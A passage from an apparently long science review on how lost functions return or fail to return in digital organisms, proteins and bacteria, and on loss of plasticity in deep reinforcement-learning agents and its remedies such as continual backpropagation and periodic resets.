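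EQU returned in 624 of the 900 replays, or 69%. The 13 founders from communities where it had failed to return regained it just as often as the others. Each did so in at least 9 of its 20 replays, and one in all 20. That founder's lineage had been down to two organisms when the scarcity ended in the original experiment. If every community had a 69% chance of regaining EQU, we would expect about 24 of the 78 to fail, close to the 26 that did.

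So at least half of the failures were reversible. In the other 13 failed communities, the old EQU lineage was extinct, and Yedid did not test whether the remaining organisms could have evolved the function. Some of these communities might have evolved it with more time.

Founders still differed more than chance would explain. The worst regained EQU in 3 of 20 replays and the best in all 20. Organisms from the same community could differ almost as much. In one community, the most common survivor of the old lineage regained EQU in 6 of 20 replays. Another survivor, the one whose descendants had regained it in the original experiment, did so in all 20, usually within 5,000 updates. Testing a single survivor is therefore a poor way to judge whether a whole population can recover.

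Yedid also ran replays from the ancestors of the organisms that evolved EQU after the scarcity. EQU evolved in more than 80% of replays when the founder's lineage had once performed it, compared with about 65% when the lineage never had. This difference was not statistically significant, but the lineages with a history of EQU evolved it significantly sooner. This is better evidence that a past function leaves something useful behind, because it compares lineages rather than whole communities.

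### How much of the old code came back

Yedid used much the same method as Ostrowski to map the instructions that EQU needed, before the scarcity and again after the function returned. In the eight communities that never lost EQU, almost all of these instructions stayed the same. In the 21 communities where an old lineage regained it, the lineage reused far fewer of them. Lineages that had performed EQU until the scarcity reused 27% of the old instructions on average, and those that had lost it earlier reused 45%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reuse in individual lineages ranged from 0% to 93%.

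One lineage rebuilt EQU mostly from its old parts, reusing 13 of the original 16 instructions. Another still had 8 of its original 15 instructions but used none of them, and EQU arose from new code elsewhere in the genome. That lineage's founder was the one that succeeded in only 3 of 20 replays. A third lineage kept 4 of its 9 instructions and reused just 2, yet its founder succeeded in every replay. Among lineages that regained EQU, those that had kept more of the old code tended to do better in replays (correlations of 0.70 and 0.64 in the two groups). But a lineage could also do well with little of the old code if its other code combined easily into EQU.

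Most of these recoveries fit Dollo's original wording, since the function came back in a different form. They are evidence against the broader claim that a complex trait cannot return.

It is less clear how far the recovery rates apply to a population that specialized under a narrow reward. Scarcity removed most of the reward for every function, so selection did little to preserve code that EQU shared with the others. Ostrowski's specialists always had one well-rewarded function, and any code it shared with a lost function would have made the lost function easier to regain. But those populations also specialized for 100,000 updates, twenty times as long as the scarcity lasted, and mutations that improve the rewarded function over that time can make the lost one harder to regain.

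### When later mutations block the way back

Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009), in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, found this kind of obstruction in a protein that detects hormones. They inferred the sequences of two ancestral versions, separated by about 40 million years, and made both proteins in the laboratory. The older one responded to three hormones, and the later one only to cortisol. Of the 37 changes between them, the team had already identified seven that could turn the older protein into a cortisol specialist, with two of the seven causing most of the shift.

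When the researchers reversed all seven changes in the later protein, it responded to no hormone, because of five other mutations. One of the two main changes had moved a helix, a coiled segment of the protein, into a new position. With the helix there, the five other mutations either improved the protein or made little difference, but they removed contacts that had supported the old position or blocked it with bulky parts. After the researchers reversed these five as well, the protein responded to all three hormones again, almost as sensitively as its ancestor.

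That route would be hard for evolution to follow. Reversing the main changes first disables the protein, while reversing the five others first does not restore the old function and usually makes the protein worse. In any order, a population would have to accumulate several useless or harmful mutations before gaining any benefit. This effect is called an "epistatic ratchet". Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which others are present, and here that dependence let the protein change in one direction but blocked direct reversal. Bridgham and colleagues expect changes that involve only one mutation, or several that act independently, to be easy to reverse. They did not rule out indirect routes through other mutations.

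Epistasis can help evolution as well as restrict it. In later work from Thornton's group, Metzger, Park and colleagues found that interactions between pairs of mutations greatly increased the number of single changes that could switch a protein from one DNA target to another (*Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, 2024).

Even when a lost function can't return by its original route, it may return by another. Kaltenbach, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence*, put an enzyme through 22 rounds of mutation and selection for a new chemical reaction. It gained 26 mutations, and its original activity fell about 100,000-fold. They then selected for the original activity, which returned to its starting level within 12 rounds. Only 5 of the 26 mutations had reverted,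 and the enzyme had gained nine new ones, so its sequence was slightly further from the original than before they reversed the selection. But the part of the enzyme where the reaction takes place had returned to nearly its original shape.

The recovered enzyme's activity on the newer reaction fell only about fivefold, so selection for the lost function had turned a specialist into a generalist. Kaltenbach and colleagues suggest that the generalist may have been an early stage of the transition back, and that making the enzyme a specialist again might require selecting directly against the newer activity.

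## Populations in constant and alternating environments

Yedid's digital communities went through one period of scarcity, and Kaltenbach's enzyme through one reversal of selection, so neither experiment shows what happens when conditions change back and forth many times. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) used Avida to compare populations that alternated between two environments with populations that stayed in one. Alternating populations might get quicker at switching between their two environments, while populations kept in one environment might get slower to adapt to a different one.

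The experiment used two environments, A and B, and six logic functions. Three of the functions doubled an organism's processor speed in A and cut it by a fifth in B. The other three did the reverse. If these multipliers compound, an organism with all three A functions runs at 8 times the base speed in A and about half the base speed in B. An organism with all six functions runs at about 4 times the base speed in both, so the design gave generalists little chance against the specialist for either environment.

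It also differs from Ostrowski's main experiment, in which the only disadvantage of an unrewarded function was the cycles it used. Here a B function was directly harmful in A, so selection worked against it throughout. These populations therefore can't show how quickly a function decays when it is merely useless.

### Counting the mutants suited to the other environment

Each population began with a program that could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. The population grew to at most 22,500 organisms and evolved for about 30,000 generations. Some populations lived only in A or only in B, while others alternated between them about every 3, 30 or 300 generations. In another treatment, the set of rewarded functions changed about every 30 generations to a random one of 64 possible combinations. For about the last 30 generations of each run, the populations that had always lived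 in B stayed there, and all the others lived in A.

Kumawat and colleagues then took the most common genome from each population and examined its mutational neighborhood. Genomes had a fixed length of 100 instructions, and a mutation could only replace one instruction with one of the 25 others, so the number of mutants one or two steps away is

$$100 \times 25 + \binom{100}{2} \times 25^2 = 2{,}500 + 3{,}093{,}750 \approx 3.1 \text{ million}$$

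They built each of these mutants, checked whether it could copy itself, and recorded which functions it performed. If the original genome was perfectly adapted to A, they counted the mutants that were perfectly adapted to B, and vice versa.

| Environment during evolution | Median number of mutants suited to the other environment |
|---|---|
| Always A | 1 |
| Always B | 0 |
| Random combination, new one about every 30 generations | 16 |
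| A and B, switching about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| A and B, switching about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |

The highest figure is about 1.5% of the neighborhood. It overstates the number of separate routes from A to B, because a single mutation that makes the switch can combine with any of 2,475 second mutations, many of them harmless. As few as about 19 single-step switches could produce the whole count. Even 19 would give a full population roughly 15 offspring suited to the other environment in every generation, at the mutation rate in these runs. If only one of a genome's 3.1 million double mutants were suited to the other environment, reaching it in one generation would take two specific copying errors in the same offspring. That would happen about once in 28,000 generations, although a population can also take the two steps separately.

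The populations that always lived in A had never performed the B functions, so their median of 1 does not reflect a loss. It shows that adapting to A does not by itself make the B functions easy to evolve, whereas repeated switching does if the same environments recur. The random treatment changed environments as often as the 30-generation cycle, but its count was not significantly higher than that of the constant populations. The gap between the two cycles in the table is harder to interpret. Populations on the slower cycle switched about 100 times and those on the faster one about 1,000 times, so the slower ones may have had fewer chances to adapt to switching.

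Genomes with many mutants suited to the other environment did not seem more fragile. They did not have significantly more mutants that failed to replicate, or significantly fewer that kept the genome's current functions.

The neighborhoods also reflected which functions had earned rewards together. To measure this, Kumawat and colleagues compared how often two functions $x$ and $y$ occurred in the same mutant with how often they would if they were independent:

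$$\text{npmi}(x,y) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

Each pair's score runs from −1 (never together) to 1 (always together). For all 15 pairs of functions, they added the score if both functions belonged to the same environment and subtracted it otherwise. The median total was 10.28 after the 30-generation cycle and 3.43 after constant A. When they removed the mutants that were perfectly adapted to the final environment, the totals fell to 3.59 and −0.43. So after the cycle, even the imperfect mutants tended to gain and lose functions in the combinations that the population had needed before.

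Ancestry records suggest how this happened. On the 30-generation cycle, the genomes that left descendants came to be near a boundary where one or two mutations turn an A specialist into a B specialist or the reverse. Many B-adapted mutants were already available before the environment switched to B. On the 300-generation cycle, they built up only after the switch. The line of descent typically matched its new environment 3 updates after a switch on the faster cycle, about a third of a generation, and 19 updates after a switch on the slower one. These figures overstate how quickly populations adapted because they cover only the lineage that eventually won, which usually had an early switching mutation.

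### Old environments and new ones

Kumawat and colleagues also tested how fast the evolved genomes adapted, because a count of mutants measures only the opportunity to adapt. They put single organisms into empty worlds that switched at various rates and let their descendants evolve for about 1,000 generations. Organisms from the 30-generation cycle adapted faster than those from shorter and longer cycles across the different switching rates.

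The result was different in an entirely new environment, which rewarded 127 functions that none of the earlier environments had rewarded. The populations evolved there for another 30,000 generations at the standard mutation rate, and the number of functions they gained did not differ significantly between the six treatments. Having tens of thousands of mutants suited to B did not help populations evolve functions that belonged to neither A nor B. Populations that had spent a long time in one constant environment could not adapt quickly to B, but their ability to evolve new functions was not detectably worse.

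That changed in a second set of runs, where the mutation rate could evolve because each offspring inherited its parent's rate with a small random deviation. The median rate started at 0.001 errors per instruction copied. It fell to about 0.000007 in constant A but stayed near 0.0009 on the 30-generation cycle, roughly 125 times higher. A well-adapted organism in constant conditions has little to gain from mutations, most of which are neutral or harmful, so lineages that copy themselves accurately outcompete others. On the 30-generation cycle, a lineage that stops mutating can't adapt to the next switch. These populations also kept their access to the other environment, with a median of 16,378.5 suitable mutants. This is a good deal lower than the figure in the table, but the difference is not statistically significant.

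These populations did differ in the environment with 127 new functions. The original ancestor's descendants gained a median of 30. Populations from the 30-generation cycle gained about 42, and every one of them exceeded that median. Populations from the 3-generation cycle gained about 18, and all of them fell below it. Populations from the constant environments also gained fewer functions than the ancestor's descendants. Adapting to constant conditions had therefore reduced their evolvability, leaving them slower to acquire new functions than the original ancestor.

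To test whether the mutation rate was responsible, Kumawat and colleagues swapped the rates. Differences between treatments appeared when organisms from the fixed-rate runs received the evolved rates, and no significant differences remained when organisms from the evolving-rate runs went back to 0.001. The populations from constant environments therefore still had the raw material for new functions but mutated too slowly to find them. Whether their mutation rates would have recovered without the reset is unknown, because the rates stayed fixed during the test.

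The mutation rate also affects which neighborhoods evolve. In further runs at five fixed rates, raising the rate on the 300-generation cycle reduced the number of mutants suited to the other environment. Biologists would expect this, because frequent mutation favors genomes that keep their function when mutated. On the 30-generation cycle, the number of these mutants rose with the mutation rate, peaked at an estimated rate of about 0.0018, and then declined.

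In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) forced four sets of eight lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to alternate by mutation between producing cellulose and not producing it. If a lineage failed to produce the required type in time, it went extinct and the researchers replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage.

In two of the sets, the winning lineages had faulty DNA repair and genome-wide mutation rates 300 and 350 times higher than before. In another, the overall rate did not change, but a seven-letter sequence near the start of one regulatory gene began to repeat. Copying errors that add or remove a repeat can switch the gene off or on, and these errors became about 10,000 times more common. As these mutations took over, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per transition. The fourth set died out. All four would have died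 out early if the researchers had not replaced failed lineages, so the result depended on selection between whole lineages, whereas in Avida ordinary competition within one population was enough.

### Penalizing a function or only withdrawing its reward

Kumawat's populations faced a penalty for every function that did not suit the current environment, but most environmental changes are milder. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) had already compared harsh and mild changes in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*. Their Avida populations started from an organism that performed both XOR and EQU with closely overlapping code. Performing XOR always multiplied an organism's processor speed by 8. In the constant treatment, performing EQU always multiplied speed by 32. In the benign cycle, this EQU reward alternated with no reward.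 In the harsh cycle, it alternated with a penalty that divided speed by 32 for performing EQU. Each full cycle took about 30 generations, and each treatment had 50 populations that evolved for about 6,000 generations.

The harsh cycle drove repeated takeovers, in which the descendants of one organism replaced the rest of the population. It averaged 88 takeovers per run, compared with 21 in the benign cycle and 18 in the constant treatment. Each takeover removed most of the population's genetic diversity. In harsh-cycle genomes, the code for EQU spread out and separated from the code for XOR. These genomes also accumulated large amounts of deactivated code, which are instructions that had once contributed to EQU and had not changed since, but that a mutation elsewhere had disabled.

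Canino-Koning and colleagues tested how easily EQU could be lost and regained by making all 3,025 one-step mutants of the most common genome in each population. More of these mutants lost EQU in populations from either cycle than in populations from constant conditions. The researchers then added a second mutation to the genomes that had lost EQU, excluding simple reversals of the first. EQU returned more often in genomes from both cycles than in those from constant conditions. Populations could therefore evolve easy switching without a penalty, although the harsh cycle had a stronger effect on some measures.

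In Canino-Koning and colleagues' analysis, the amounts of active and deactivated EQU code together explained 47% of the variation in how often EQU returned, but active code accounted for most of that. This only weakly supports their suggestion, roughly, that the deactivated code acted as a memory. A simpler explanation is that repeated loss and repair had made the code for EQU longer, which gave mutations more places to break or fix it.

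The second half of the experiment ran for another 200,000 updates, with a small speed bonus for 75 additional functions. Some populations continued on their old cycle, while others received a constant reward for EQU instead.

Populations that stayed on the benign cycle discovered significantly more of the new functions than those that stayed on the harsh one, and performed far more of them at the end. But they did not perform significantly more than the populations from constant conditions.

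The weakness of the harsh-cycle populations was mostly temporary. When the cycle stopped, they started slowly, probably because they had so little genetic diversity, but then discovered about as many new functions as the constant populations. While the cycle continued, an organism's survival depended on gaining or dropping EQU in time, and a bonus of about 20% for a new function made little difference. Before the new functions earned any reward, the harsh-cycle populations had found more of them than the other treatments, with a median of 28 compared with 22. They explored more widely, but selection on EQU gave them little chance to keep what they found.

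The two Avida studies largely agree. In both, populations that alternated between the same conditions evolved genomes only a mutation or two away from suiting the other condition, but this gave no significant lasting advantage with entirely new functions as long as the mutation rate was fixed. The studies differ mainly in which effects they could detect. Canino-Koning and colleagues never let the mutation rate evolve, so they could not have seen the effect that made Kumawat's cyclic populations better at new functions. Because Kumawat and colleagues tested new functions only after the switching had stopped, they could not measure how much a continuing harsh cycle interferes.

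### When alternation does harm

Both studies used Avida and only a few logic functions, so their results might depend on the environments chosen. *The variability of evolvability* (Petak, Frati and colleagues, 2025) examined 105 pairs of environments in a different model. Each simulated individual was a row of 22 cells controlled by a network of genes, and its fitness depended on how closely the cells' activity over time matched a target pattern. In the alternating runs, the target switched between two patterns every 300 generations.

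Alternating between targets had no consistent effect on the best fitness that a population reached. For some pairs of targets, alternating populations found better solutions to both than populations that evolved on one target alone, while for other pairs they found worse solutions to both. Average fitness tended to rise. Genomes also tended to become more tolerant of mutation, which Petak and colleagues attribute to alternation moving populations away from solutions that a small change would ruin.

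They looked more closely at 15 of the pairs. In only two, populations became increasingly likely, as Kumawat's had, to produce offspring suited to the new target after a switch. In two others, a single genome came to produce both patterns, using the different starting states of the cells as a cue. The penalties in Kumawat's experiment discouraged this kind of generalist, and an organism with no way to sense its environment could hardly become one.

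The harmful cases are closest to a specialization trap. In one of them, after a population had adapted to the first target, almost no mutation changed its fitness on the second. Selection had almost nothing to act on, and the population was in a worse position to adapt than a random one. In a pair where alternation helped, many mutations of the genome adapted to the first target improved its fitness on the second. Petak and colleagues set aside the two pairs that produced generalists. Across the remaining pairs, the spread in the mutations' effects on fitness on the second target explained about half of the variation in whether alternation helped or hurt. Time in another environment can therefore help a population escape a poor solution or lead it into one, and it is hard to tell which without testing the mutations.

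### Falling behind in a rare environment

In the alternating experiments, the whole population experienced one environment at a time. More often, organisms encounter both environments within the same generation, and one is rarer than the other. Bono, Draghi and Turner (2020) point out in *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion* that a generalist in this position faces weaker selection in each environment than a specialist would, so it tends to adapt to each more slowly. Jeremy Draghi models the possible consequences in *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs*.

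In the main version, 10,000 organisms look for a place to reproduce. They encounter the common environment, A, 75% of the time and the rare one, B, 25%. Separate sets of 100 genes determine performance in A ($w_A$) and in B ($w_B$). Each gene has one good variant, which raises performance in its own environment by 1% and has no effect in the other. No mutation involves a trade-off, so an organism can be perfect in both environments. Organisms start with 31 good variants in each set, which gives them about half the maximum performance in both environments.

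A further gene sets the probability that an organism rejects B when it encounters it and goes on searching. Searching again is dangerous, with a 25% chance of death each time. If $p$ is the frequency of B and $c$ the risk of death, rejecting B pays only when

$$(1-c)(1-p)\,w_A > \bigl(1-p(1-c)\bigr)\,w_B$$

With both at 0.25, an organism must perform at least 1.44 times as well in A as in B before accepting only A is worthwhile. At the start it performs equally well in each, so selection favors accepting both.

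The imbalance comes from how often organisms use each skill. Three-quarters of them reproduce in A, so a 1% improvement in A initially raises average fitness about three times as much as a 1% improvement in B, and performance in A rises faster. Without recombination the gap grows further, because a lineage with an improvement in B usually loses to lineages with improvements in A. If the ratio passes 1.44, mutants that reject B begin to spread. Once most organisms avoid B, selection hardly acts on the genes for it. Because most random changes to a good variant are harmful, performance in B then decays, which makes B even less worth accepting. In some runs, performance in B falls below its starting level.

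The last stage is loss by neglect, but the population brought the neglect about by its own choices, much as a reinforcement-learning agent can.

Without recombination, all 400 simulated populations became specialists on A, compared with 204 of 400 with free recombination. Recombination reduces the competition between improvements in A and B, but organisms still use B less than A. Half of the populations specialized when B made up about 25% of encounters with free recombination, or about 37% without recombination.

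Specialization permanently lowered these populations' fitness. A perfect generalist in this model has an average fitness of 1. A perfect specialist on A has an average fitness of about 0.92, because roughly 8% of specialists die while looking for a place in A. Yet none of the 28,000 populations that Draghi followed in one large set of simulations switched strategies in the second half of its run, a period of 200,000 generations.

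Nothing strictly prevents a specialist from regaining its skill in B, since improvements there do it no harm, but they also do it almost no good. A specialist that is perfect in A benefits from accepting B only once it has about 63 of the 100 good variants for B. Without selection, mutation would tend to carry it toward about 5. The population would have to accumulate dozens of improvements, despite steady harmful mutation, before any of them became useful. It can still adapt to B, and if the experimenter forced it to live there, selection would start to rebuild the missing skill at once.

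Specialization in the model requires both skills to start well below their maximum, because a population that is already good at both never develops the gap. Organisms must also be able to avoid the rare environment, which many cannot do. The model does not let specialists evolve toward B, but this probably changes little because B is the rarer environment. In the basic version, crowding in A does not reduce reproduction there. When Draghi added this effect, populations still specialized, but under a narrower range of conditions. Making harmful mutations less common also reduced specialization, but only in populations with the most recombination.

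The model does not show how common such traps are in nature. The first step has some experimental support. Draghi cites work by Venkataram and colleagues in which rapid improvement in one trait stalled adaptation in another. None of this work tests whether real populations then abandon the neglected environment and stay away from it even when returning would benefit them.

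## Reinforcement-learning agents that stop being able to learn

Kumawat's digital organisms adapted faster after cycling many times between two environments. But deep reinforcement-learning agents, whose policies depend on multi-layer neural networks, may learn each task more slowly than they did the first time as they cycle between tasks, and eventually stop learning it at all. Draghi's specialists stayed bad at using the rare environment because they avoided it, but these agents fail to improve even when they return to an old task for millions of steps.

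Psychologists saw this loss of plasticity around 2000 in small networks that modeled how people learn words. Machine-learning researchers later described it under several other names, such as "primacy bias", an agent's tendency to overfit to its earliest experience.

### Atari games in rotation

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested Rainbow, an agent that other researchers had tuned to play Atari 2600 video games. Rainbow's network estimates the total future reward from each action, and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. It trained on a replay buffer, which stored its most recent one million frames of experience.

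Researchers usually train an agent on one game for 200 million frames. Abbas and colleagues instead had a single agent play five games in a fixed order, for 20 million frames each, and then repeat the sequence. They never reset the weights or emptied the replay buffer. But 80 million frames passed between visits to the same game, so when the agent returned, the buffer held nothing from the earlier visit.

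The agent did fairly well on its first visit to each game. On later visits to most of the games, it learned more slowly and usually ended with a lower score, until its scores stopped improving. The pattern was similar with ten games, with visits of 10 or 50 million frames, and with DQN, the simpler agent that Rainbow builds on.

Forgetting alone can't explain Rainbow's decline. An agent that forgot everything between visits but could still learn normally would repeat its first-visit learning curve each time, so its savings would be zero. Abbas and colleagues used that repeated curve as their benchmark instead of training a fresh agent for every visit. Rainbow fell below it, so its savings were negative. Each curve averages only five runs because the longest experiments took 50 days, so the results show that such failures can happen, but not that they always will.

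Abbas and colleagues then tracked the network's weights and prediction errors over ten visits to the game Alien. On the tenth visit, the weights moved only 20% as far as on the first. The agent's prediction errors were still large and growing, so the weights had not slowed because it had mastered the game. In an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames, the errors shrank, but the weights still moved 75% as far as at the start.

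Smaller changes, between modes of the same game, had mixed effects. When the agent cycled through ten modes of Breakout, it lost plasticity, most of all in modes that changed the controls, for example by letting the player catch the ball. In Freeway, it relearned each mode faster on later visits and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in all but one mode. How much an agent loses seems to depend on how the tasks differ, but Abbas and colleagues found this hard to judge in advance.

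### A walking robot and long sequences of images

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk forward using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from the agent's latest experience and keeps little of its older experience. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between the robot's feet and the floor to a random value from a hundredfold range, so the robot had to adjust its walk.

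Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change in friction, then kept getting worse. The agent's first 2 million steps are the closest this experiment has to a fresh network for comparison. Because friction was random in every run, later periods should have been about as hard on average as the first.

The robot also failed when friction never changed. Over 30 runs, its average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, so they would miss the decline. Two other simulated robots gave similar results. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both kinds of loss, saying that the agent forgot a good way of walking and could not learn one again.

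A robot that walks badly also collects worse data, so poor results in reinforcement learning can reflect poor exploration as well as a damaged network. Supervised tasks avoid this confusion because the experimenter supplies the data. Dohare and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. It correctly classified up to 88% of test images on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89% to 77% on a test where guessing would score 50%.

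In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognize 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time while it kept training on all the earlier ones. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same images. Earlier training helped at first, but the advantage began to disappear after 40 kinds, and by 100 the continually trained network was 5% less accurate than the new one. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since the old images stayed in the training data.

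### Why training stops working

The training procedure is the same on the thousandth task as on the first. The main difference is the starting weights, which are small random numbers for the first task but have been trained on the previous task by the thousandth. Researchers have proposed several reasons why trained weights are a worse starting point.

One is that units become inactive. In most of these networks, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise:

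$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

If the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights $w$ then don't affect the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training can't revive the unit unless its inputs change. In Abbas's experiment, fewer than 1% of the units in the network's later layers ended up active.

To test whether inactive units caused the loss of plasticity, Abbas and colleagues gave each unit two outputs, one for positive totals and one for negative totals, so that one of them is practically always active. About half of the outputs stayed active, and each time the agent returned to any of the five games, it performed at least as well as on its first visit. The change didn't speed up learning in agents that played a single game, and it preserved plasticity even in a smaller network, so the benefit didn't come simply from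 a better or bigger design. This is good evidence that inactive units were the main problem for Rainbow. They can't be the whole explanation elsewhere, because Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that networks often lose plasticity without them.

Another proposed cause is that the weights grow too large. A training step of a given size changes a large weight by a smaller proportion. Large weights can also make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. The effective learning rate is roughly the size of each step relative to the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising this rate again can restore much of a network's early ability to learn new features. If so, networks can recover some of the lost ability without having any weights replaced.

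The units may also stop responding in distinct ways. Researchers measure this with the effective rank of a layer,

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the layer's activity that follows its $k$-th independent pattern. If all the units rise and fall together, the effective rank is 1. If 100 patterns contribute equally, it is 100. A layer with few patterns gives the next task little to build on.

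Dohare and colleagues compared these three changes under several training methods. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, using a new scrambling for each of 800 tasks. Adam is a popular optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Dropout randomly switches units off during training, and L2 regularization penalizes large weights. Shrink and Perturb shrinks all the weights and adds a little noise. Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues developed, keeps replacing a few little-used units.

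| Training method | Average weight size | Inactive units | Effective rank | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | Keeps growing | Keep increasing | Keeps falling | Steady |
| Adam | Similar to ordinary | About 60% | Falls sharply early on | Catastrophic |
| Dropout | Similar to ordinary | Similar to ordinary | Similar to ordinary | Worse than ordinary |
| L2 regularization | Stops growing | Keep increasing | Keeps falling | Reduced |
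| Shrink and Perturb | Stops growing | Fewer, but still many | Lower than ordinary | Almost none |
| Continual backpropagation | Stops growing | Almost none | Stays high | None |

Every method that stopped the weights from growing reduced the loss of plasticity. L2 regularization helped even though the network kept losing features and accumulating inactive units, so large weights probably do some harm independently of those two problems. The evidence that low effective rank causes the loss of plasticity is weaker, because Shrink and Perturb almost eliminated it despite producing a lower rank than ordinary training. Dropout made the loss of plasticity worse without much effect on weight size, inactive units or effective rank, so something other than these three must also contribute.

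That missing factor may be the curvature of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. A network can lose curvature in many directions at once. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) reports that the number of curved directions at the start of a new task fell when networks lost plasticity and stayed roughly constant when they didn't. The other changes may partly cause this drop, since an inactive unit's incoming weights don't affect the loss and so add flat directions. The study did not establish what makes networks lose curvature.

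Lyle and colleagues found that training made the loss function more steeply curved. It did so more than random weight changes of the same size, so the steepening did not come just from moving away from the starting weights. This is compatible with the finding that the loss function goes flat if it becomes very steep in a few directions and flat in many others. Lyle and colleagues also tested weight size, rank and inactive units as explanations, but none accounted for the lost ability to learn across all their tasks. The remedies that helped most were thought to smooth the loss function, such as layer normalization, which rescales the activity in each layer.

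Some of the damage comes from the optimizer. Adam sets the size of each step by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square:

$$\text{step} \propto \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

With standard settings, $\hat m$ covers roughly the last 10 updates and $\hat v$ roughly the last 1,000. Suppose a weight's gradient has been constant and then becomes 100 times larger, as it might when the task changes. The numerator, $\hat m$, adjusts faster than $\hat v$, so within about ten updates the steps grow to around 6.5 times their usual size. If both averages cover the same period, the steps never exceed their usual size. Dohare and colleagues made the two periods equal for the walking robot, and PPO did much better under changing friction but still declined, so the standard settings caused only part of the failure.

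### Replacing a few units at a time

Continual backpropagation adds one operation to ordinary training. After each update, it revises a usefulness score for every hidden unit:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and the $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small. The algorithm replaces a tiny share of the units in each layer, starting with the lowest-scoring. Each new unit has random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it adds nothing to the network's output. The algorithm does not replace a new unit until it reaches a set age, because otherwise it would have the lowest score and be replaced immediately.

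Units are replaced slowly. In the experiment with 100 kinds of image, the rate was one in 100,000 units per update, so a layer of 512 units had one replaced about every 200 updates. This prevented any loss of plasticity relative to networks trained from scratch. On the 5,000th task of telling two kinds of object apart, the network reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while a fully reinitialized network took about 125. The savings formula would give 0.92, but the task was new, so the network was reusing general features rather than recovering an old skill.

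With continual backpropagation, the walking robot showed little or no loss of plasticity under changing friction, and under constant friction it kept improving for all 50 million steps. Dohare and colleagues added mild L2 regularization because continual backpropagation alone was too sensitive to its settings. L2 regularization alone also prevented the collapse, but it had to be about ten times stronger, which kept the weights so small that the robot couldn't find better ways to walk.

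Dohare and colleagues compare the method to evolution, since it generates random variants and removes the least useful. The method keeps the network able to learn but, like natural selection, does nothing to preserve skills that are no longer used. It scores units only on current data, so it may replace a unit that an earlier task needed but the present one does not.

Abbas's repaired agent learned each game normally on every visit, but it kept nothing from the previous visit and had to start over each time. In most of the games, an agent that played without interruption pulled further ahead with each of the repaired agent's visits.

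### What a reset costs

A blunter remedy is to reset the whole network from time to time. If the agent has a large replay buffer, it can relearn from stored experience, but its performance drops sharply after each reset. Without a buffer, it has to start again from nothing.

Maheshwari and colleagues' method, AltNet, avoids the drop in performance after a reset by using two networks. One controls the agent while the other learns from the same experience. They swap roles at fixed intervals, and only the network that has just given up control is reset, so a newly reset network never controls the agent. In four simulated control tasks, AltNet's average score over training was about 38% higher than the same algorithm's without resets, and about 12% higher than with ordinary full resets. Shrinking the two networks to the combined size of one made little difference, so the gain did not come from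 extra capacity.

PPO keeps no replay buffer. On the walking robot, AltNet scored nearly twice as high as standard PPO over 10 million steps, while ordinary resets made performance collapse. In the experiments that used a buffer, performance fell when Maheshwari and colleagues cut its size from 1 million steps to 400,000. It also fell when they stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, even though the agent had nearly stopped improving by then. The skill therefore survives a reset only because the other network and the stored experience preserve it. Each AltNet test used a single task, so the tests do not show whether AltNet would preserve skills learned on an earlier task.

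Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, tried to preserve a network's knowledge inside the network. They trained teams of agents on a series of tasks and then returned them to one they had already mastered. Given the same training time, the experienced teams did worse than teams that started from scratch, which is direct evidence of negative savings. They traced the problem partly to units whose gradients were very small relative to their weights. When they made more units behave this way, learning got worse, so such units can cause the problem.

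Their remedy replaces each of these units with three: a frozen copy of the original, a new trainable unit, and a frozen unit that initially cancels the trainable one's output. The replacement doesn't immediately change the network's behavior, but it lets part of the network learn again. This protects existing behavior better than a full reset does, though later training can still change it. Another option is to store whole policies separately, as archives of evolved robots do.

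Remedies do not always transfer between algorithms. In a preliminary comparison on the walking robot, Dohare and colleagues found that ReDo, an earlier method that resets inactive units, did worse than L2 regularization alone. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found that methods that had worked for agents with replay buffers often failed to help algorithms like PPO, which learn only from fresh experience.

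### Abrupt and gradual change

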